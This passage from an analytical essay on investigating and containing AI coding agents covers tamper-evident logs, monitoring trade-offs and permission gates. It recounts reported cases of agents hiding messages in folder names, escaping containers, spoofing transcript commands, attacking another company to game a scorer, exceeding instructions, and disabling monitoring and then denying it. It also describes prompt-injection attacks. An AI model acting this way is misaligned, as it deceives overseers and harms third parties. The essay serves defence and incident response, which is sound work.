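OpenClaw's transcripts are plain text files in a folder the agent can normally write to, so it could delete lines from them. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with the runtime logs, because a tool call that appears only in the logs may be a sign of tampering. This would catch a careless edit, but an agent hiding its actions could probably edit the logs too, or wait a day for OpenClaw to delete them.

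Khan and Kumar K S propose a ledger that makes edits detectable. Each entry *e* has a hash, which the software computes from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Changing one entry changes its hash and therefore every later hash. When Khan and Kumar K S altered a single field in the middle of their ledger, the check detected the change. The ledger took up a fifth as much space as the original transcripts.

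However, an agent with write access to the whole ledger could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, so the team needs to keep at least the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach. The chain also can't show whether an entry was accurate when the software recorded it.

Copying full transcripts to another computer solves part of this problem but also spreads any secrets in them. Khan and Kumar K S found strings resembling credentials in 1,326 records, across 16 of the 45 sessions. Their ledger avoids this by leaving out messages, commands and output, but that also removes the user's request, which investigators need to determine whether the user authorised the action. A team that wants to investigate attribution will need to keep the full transcript as well, under tight access.

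### Stated reasoning as evidence of motive

Unlike ordinary malware, an agent may leave pages of reasoning about its choices in its transcript. Gruber and Hilgert regard this reasoning as the closest available approximation to the agent's intent, but they give two reasons for caution.

The saved text may not be the model's actual reasoning, because OpenClaw can store only what the provider returns, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data. Even complete reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Gruber and Hilgert cite tests, by providers and by independent researchers, in which models frequently failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. Anthropic came to a similar view of Mythos 5's statements that its targets were simulated.

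Stated reasoning is probably better evidence of what an agent had noticed than of why it acted. If the agent wrote that a server belonged to another company and then attacked it, the investigator can rule out simple ignorance. The agent's reason for going ahead is less certain, even if it gave one. An explanation it gives later, when asked, is weaker evidence still, because the model may have little to go on besides the transcript the investigator already has.

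### Linking one session to another

The cause of a harmful action may lie in an earlier session. For instance, an agent might write the wrong server name into a project file, and an agent in another session might rely on it a week later.

Khan and Kumar K S tested a simple rule for finding such connections, which links two sessions if one starts within ten minutes of the other's end. They compared it with a method that links two sessions if the later one reads a file that the earlier one was the last to change. The file method linked 24 pairs. The ten-minute rule linked seven pairs, including six of those 24, and missed the other 18. It missed so many because the median delay between the write and the later read was 8.8 days.

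The 24 pairs are also an imperfect standard. The prototype compared file paths but not contents, so a person could have rewritten a file between the two sessions without the prototype detecting it. The agent may also have read a file without being influenced by it. All the sessions came from one developer, whose habits may be unusual. Still, a team that keeps its records for only a few days would lose the record of the earlier session in many such pairs.

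### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest test of these methods so far followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end" and reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

The company could answer most of the usual questions about an intruder. It reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and Elastic describes the route as familiar. A malicious dataset made a processing server disclose files and then run the attacker's code. The attacker collected credentials there and used them to move through several server clusters.

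Finding out who was responsible for the attack depended partly on luck. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask it to revoke some credentials. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack.

OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

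OpenAI then invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise.

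### The records METR had

The agents communicated through Artifactory, a store they downloaded software packages from. Each agent could create folders in the store's cache and read the names of folders others had created, so they wrote messages as folder names. OpenAI gave METR about 1.2 million of these entries, which formed more than 70,000 messages and files. METR also received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning.

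METR at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied the transcripts of every agent that a simple search could connect to the message board.

To check this larger set, METR took 100 random messages and searched for the agent that had written each one. It found the exact action behind 93 and a probable author for another six. METR concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because some stopped early and others had lost sections when the agents' containers reset.

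The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example by running the `date` command. In tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was wrong by about nine hours.

Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory in June, so OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July. The switch erased the messages on the previous board, and METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. Saving a copy of the old cache first would have preserved this evidence without delaying the clean-up much.

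### Who joined and what they wanted

The figure of about 1,200 agents comes from the search for transcripts that mention the message board. To find out how many of these agents attacked Hugging Face, METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript. The model flagged about 700 agents as having attacked the company's systems or clearly helped the attack, for instance by searching the web for exposed Hugging Face credentials. This total therefore depends on the model's judgement of what counts as helping.

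For motives, METR had the model analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the test's automated scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
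| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or transcripts were the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

The agents' actions support the emphasis on the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they could calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Many also had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the calculated flags would have passed.

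An investigator with only Hugging Face's telemetry could easily have concluded that somebody wanted to steal data or test answers. The transcripts also help show who was responsible for the decision to attack. Each agent was told to use only the specified flaw, and agents often acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But agents also took assignments from each other, so an investigator tracing an order back might reach another agent before a person.

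### Transcripts with false commands

Many agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them. Some edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the real transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism.

Other agents broke out of their containers and interfered with the program that ran their tool calls. They could then request one command and have a different one run. In one test, an agent requested a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

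All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. METR found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry. But its search missed at least one falsified command that it knew about from elsewhere, and a more skilful forgery would be harder to detect. Keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach protected the records from later edits, but could not guarantee that the commands and outputs were genuine when OpenAI recorded them. Checking whether they were genuine would require separate telemetry from a part of the system the agents didn't control.

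The agents did little to disguise their written reasoning, even when it described a plan to deceive the scorer. This makes it somewhat more credible evidence of motive than reasoning from agents that expected someone to read it.

### What METR could not establish

METR found frequent attempts to evade automated security checks but only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. The clearest examples included malicious changes to Hugging Face code with harmless-sounding descriptions. METR could not rule out stronger cases, partly because many transcripts were millions of tokens long and it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading.

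That model was also under investigation, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The rest ran mostly or entirely on an unreleased research model. In its analysis, the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. Using a different company's model for some of the analysis would have been a useful check.

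METR could not replay the incident with the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. METR therefore had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote and did in the original runs.

The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR couldn't explain why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. It suspects some outside process ended their runs. They probably never had the chance to submit their answers, so nobody knows whether they would have fooled the scorer.

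## When does treating the agent as hostile help, and when does it do harm?

METR's investigators spent six days on the Hugging Face records and still had to infer the agents' motives. An analyst responding to a live alert may have only minutes, and usually has to act before anyone knows whether the agent is hijacked, overeager or mistaken. When malware analysts are this uncertain about a program, they assume it is hostile, and there are good reasons to do the same with an agent.

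### The case for assuming hostility

A helpful agent can start working against its user partway through a task. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. To find the payment, the agent reads her transaction history, where an attacker called Eve has left a note posing as Alice and asking for the money to go to Eve. If the agent follows the note, Eve can use Alice's bank access.

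Attacks like this still worked on some leading products in mid-2026. Trajectory Labs' prompt injections all failed against Claude in auto mode, but against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex they succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer on and 19.03% of the time with full access. These figures come from Anthropic, which commissioned the test and used it to promote its own product, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. Even a 5.83% success rate could be worthwhile to an attacker, because planting text on a web page takes almost no effort.

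Nobody can verify an agent's intent from outside. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied doing so. The company had no "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour. A customer's security team knows much less about a model than the company that trained it.

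Intent also makes no difference to the immediate damage. Deleting a database destroys the same data whether the agent misread a name or followed an attacker's instructions. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions and responds to all of them by blocking the action.

Finally, precautions against a hostile agent, such as least privilege, also work on a careless one, so a team that plans for the hostile case doesn't need to predict which kind of agent it will get. Precautions meant only for a careless agent can fail against a hostile one. For example, an instruction not to leak files may be enough for a well-meaning agent, but an attacker's text can override it.

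### What the assumption costs

These arguments strongly support limiting an agent's access and blocking its dangerous actions, but they give weaker support for killing the agent's process or isolating the machine once the action has been blocked.

Killing malware destroys nothing the owner wants, but stopping an agent halfway through the user's work can leave a database partly converted or a project unable to build. Isolating the laptop also cuts the developer off from colleagues and servers.

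Ending a session after any refusal does harm when the refusal is a false alarm. In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, had included at least one refusal. If every refusal had ended the session, Gusto would have lost about one session in ten, some of them over harmless actions.

OpenAI's monitoring service for developers ends some sessions, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that there is no general way to resume them. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so the harmful action may already be complete, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI advises developers to keep the records and have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended work. This response is sensible after a serious incident, but OpenAI also warns that the monitor can flag legitimate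 activity, in which case the user loses the conversation needlessly.

Very strict permissions can also stop agents from doing harmless work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models under a policy that let them read records but change nothing. The success rate of attacks planted in the material they read fell from 22.3% to 3.8%, but the share of harmless tasks they completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, where harmless requests required no changes, the policy didn't reduce completion. Strict permissions therefore do little harm where the job doesn't need the access, but most coding tasks require changing files.

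Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. EDR records an agent's commands under the developer's account, so a search for passwords may look like theft by an employee. The developer may never have seen the command or be able to explain it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. The survey wasn't specific to coding agents, but a developer who expects an accusation has one more reason to hide an agent from the security team.

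Full monitoring intrudes on users' privacy in a way that malware analysis mostly avoids. To judge whether a user authorised an action, a monitor has to read the conversation, which may include unreleased code, personal messages and passwords. Canale and Soulis designed their Agent Detector never to read content or block anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge. Not reading content protects privacy, but it also means the tool can't distinguish a deletion the user requested from one they didn't. One compromise is for software to read every session and for people to open only those it flags.

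### When people switch protection off

People may turn off controls that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had used bypass mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

The 62% includes anyone who has ever done either, and silencing one kind of prompt is much less drastic than turning off every check. Users also weaken the checks through their settings. In June, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one nearly as broad.

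These figures don't show why people bypassed the prompts or how many of the sessions ran in a sandbox, where doing so can be reasonable. Anthropic published them when announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in making manual prompts look bad. Gusto's experience does support the link between friction and bypassing, since the company adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether.

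A milder control can protect more than a strict one if people often turn the strict one off. Suppose a strict control stops 95% of harmful actions while it is on, but people turn it off in a quarter of sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, it stops about 71% of them overall. A milder control that stays on in every session and stops 83% would prevent more harmful actions.

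An organisation can also remove the bypass option, which is reasonable on machines with access to important systems, but some developers may then switch to an agent the organisation doesn't know about. Canale and Soulis cite a model of workplace AI use in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline policy. The result comes only from a model, but it fits the long history of employees installing unapproved software to get their work done.

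### Refusing and letting the agent continue

Unlike malware, an agent can use an explanation, because its next action depends on the text it receives. A defender can refuse one action and give the reason, suggest a safer route, or have the harness ask the user. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that treats refusals as a normal part of operation rather than as errors. In one mode, the agent responds to a refusal by proposing a route that avoids the forbidden resource or by asking the user how to proceed.

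Claude Code's auto mode works in a similar way. When a command is refused, the model receives the reason in place of the command's output, then chooses another action or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the harness returns to manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the process instead.

Anthropic gives examples from its own staff. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Killing either session would have prevented the same harm, but the user would have lost the rest of the work. Anthropic picked these cases for an announcement, and they don't show how often an agent goes on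 to try something worse.

Letting the agent continue does give it more chances. In March, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions. If every harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

For 20 attempts it is about 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that catches one command will probably catch a close variant. Few agents would make 20 harmful attempts, either. The limits still matter, but nobody has established what they should be, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists the right number of refusals as an open question.

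The wording of a refusal may matter too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It recommends stating that the action did not happen and what refused it, such as a person, a rule or a safety check. In *Shall We Approve?*, the reason given for a refusal names the boundary the command would have crossed but leaves out secret values such as passwords, so the refusal doesn't leak them.

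Sankar and colleagues compared refusals with and without reasons on customer-service tasks. With reasons, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and refused actions that the agents later completed in an acceptable form rose from 34 to 48, still fewer than one refused action in ten. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance, and the largest of the five models did worse with reasons. We can't tell from this experiment whether larger models make better use of a reason.

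Telling the agent why an action was blocked can help even after the agent has been hijacked. In the refund example, Ma and colleagues' system blocks the payment to Eve and warns the agent that the user never named that recipient. The agent then pays Bob, and Alice gets what she asked for. The system let no malicious action through in tests on two open models, but the attacks came from five fixed templates. An attacker who could see the refusals might use the reasons to adjust the next attempt.

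### A written rule and an enforced gate

Many teams put a file of written rules in a project and rely on the agent to follow it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with an enforced gate. It tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) with permission prompts off. Each agent worked on small projects with no rules file, a one-page rules file, or a neutral file of similar length with no checkable rules.

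All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four boundaries. One was a web address that refused the agent's request, next to an older address marked "do not use" that would have worked. The others were a destructive administrator command, a planted instruction to send out an access token, and a recommendation to install a made-up software package. For these tests, the rules file included an extra rule about the boundary being tested. The gate was a simple filter, with no language model, that blocked a fixed list of requests and recorded each attempt.

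Each cell in the table covers 15 runs, five per agent.

| Boundary | No file: runs with a blocked attempt | Rules file: runs with a blocked attempt | Neutral file, no gate: runs that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address marked "do not use" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive command | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Planted instruction | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Planted package | 0 (no gate) | 0 (no gate) | 1 |

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in five of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every request. Without a gate, agents crossed a boundary in four of the 60 runs with the neutral file, two with Codex and two with OpenCode.

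These counts are too small to show whether the rules file changed anything. Dhuri also meant to run the no-file and rules-file conditions without the gate, but a script error left it on for the three boundaries that involved web requests. The study therefore can't show how often the file alone would have prevented a crossing at those boundaries. The gate's perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance.

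The destructive-command test offers one hint that written rules can help. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs without a rules file, but in none of the five runs with one. In one of the runs with the rules file, however, it tried to run the forbidden command with an administrator's token, and the gate stopped it.

One rule also caused an unexpected problem. It required certain web requests to carry an identifier that prevents duplicate payments, and Codex applied it to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned. Codex's score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex's reading was defensible, since the file also said to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. A gate avoids these differences in interpretation because it treats every agent the same.

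After the address was refused, the agents stopped and reported the problem in 44 of 45 runs. Refusal alone was usually a sufficient response in this simple test, although agents in longer and harder tasks have often looked for workarounds.

### One blocked credential under three responses

Ben asks a coding agent to publish a new version of his company's website, but the publishing login has expired. The agent then tries to read a file of cloud keys that belongs to another project, and the security software blocks the attempt.

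The same alert could come from an overeager agent looking for any login that works, or from an agent that read a troubleshooting page where an attacker had planted an instruction to collect keys and send them away.

| Response | If the agent is overeager | If the agent is hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the machine | Ben loses the session and perhaps an afternoon's work, and has to explain a command he never saw | The agent can't send anything more from the laptop, but the planted page is still online and any key it took earlier still works |
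| Refuse with a reason | The agent will probably report that the login has expired, which costs a minute or two | The agent may return to Ben's task, or may look for another way to get the keys |
| Ask the user | Ben renews the login and the work continues | Ben may realise that the website doesn't need those keys, or may approve the request out of habit |

Isolation is clearly best if the agent is hijacked and clearly worst if it isn't, so the choice between isolating and refusing depends on how likely a hijacking is. Let *q* be that probability, *W* the cost of isolating the machine, and *L* the average further loss that isolation would prevent if the agent were hijacked. Isolation is worth it when

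qL > W, or q > W/L

If isolating an agent takes five hours of work and would prevent a loss equivalent to 500 hours, it is worth doing once the chance of a hijacking exceeds 1%. Real attacks made up about 0.02% of the AI-related alerts that Fishbein reviewed, and none of them was a hijacked agent. On these numbers, refusing is better than isolating for an average alert.

Other evidence can raise *q* a lot. If the agent had just opened an unfamiliar web page and its command would have sent the keys to an unknown address, the chance of a hijacking could easily be above 1%. The analyst should then isolate the machine and replace any keys the agent could have read. Repeated attempts are weaker evidence, because overeager agents also keep trying.

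The threshold also depends on the agent's access. If the keys expire within an hour and open only a test server, the loss might equal 20 hours, and isolation would make sense only above 25%. Least privilege therefore lets a team respond more gently, because wrongly trusting the agent does less damage.

Ben is the one person who knows what he meant, but asking him helps only if he reads the question. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. The harness should also write the question itself, showing which file the agent has requested and where the contents would go, because a hijacked agent could make the request sound routine.

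A team can combine these responses. The harness could block the read, pause the session without discarding it, and prompt Ben to confirm the request. If he doesn't recognise it, an analyst can still isolate the machine. The main drawback is the delay. The agent can do nothing further while it waits, provided the pause also stops any programs it has started.

### Exempting an agent because of its vendor

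If a security team responds to a week of false alarms by exempting a well-known agent from all its rules, anyone who can get text in front of the agent may benefit from the exemption. The usual justification, that a reputable company made the agent, is a good reason to believe that the harness contains no malware, but it doesn't make everything the agent does safe. Alice's bank would make the same mistake if it approved every payment from her agent because it trusted the company that built it.

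Anthropic and OpenAI don't trust their own agents this much. Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, and OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use. Both companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

An exemption for a product also covers whatever model the vendor uses in it. Dhuri had planned to test Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model setting out of the command, and Codex used GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Codex's session files showed him which model had run. If a team tests an agent in the spring and exempts it, the agent could be running an untested model by autumn.

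A blanket exemption is also hard to correct, because it removes the alerts that would show it was a mistake. Logging the exempted actions without raising alerts would preserve that evidence, and an expiry date on the exemption would force someone to review it.

*A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, which Microsoft wrote for users of its device-management software, recommends identifying which agents are present, deciding how to handle each one, and applying controls that match its approved use. For Ben's agent, that might mean letting it use the website's publishing login without an alert while still blocking it from every other project's keys.
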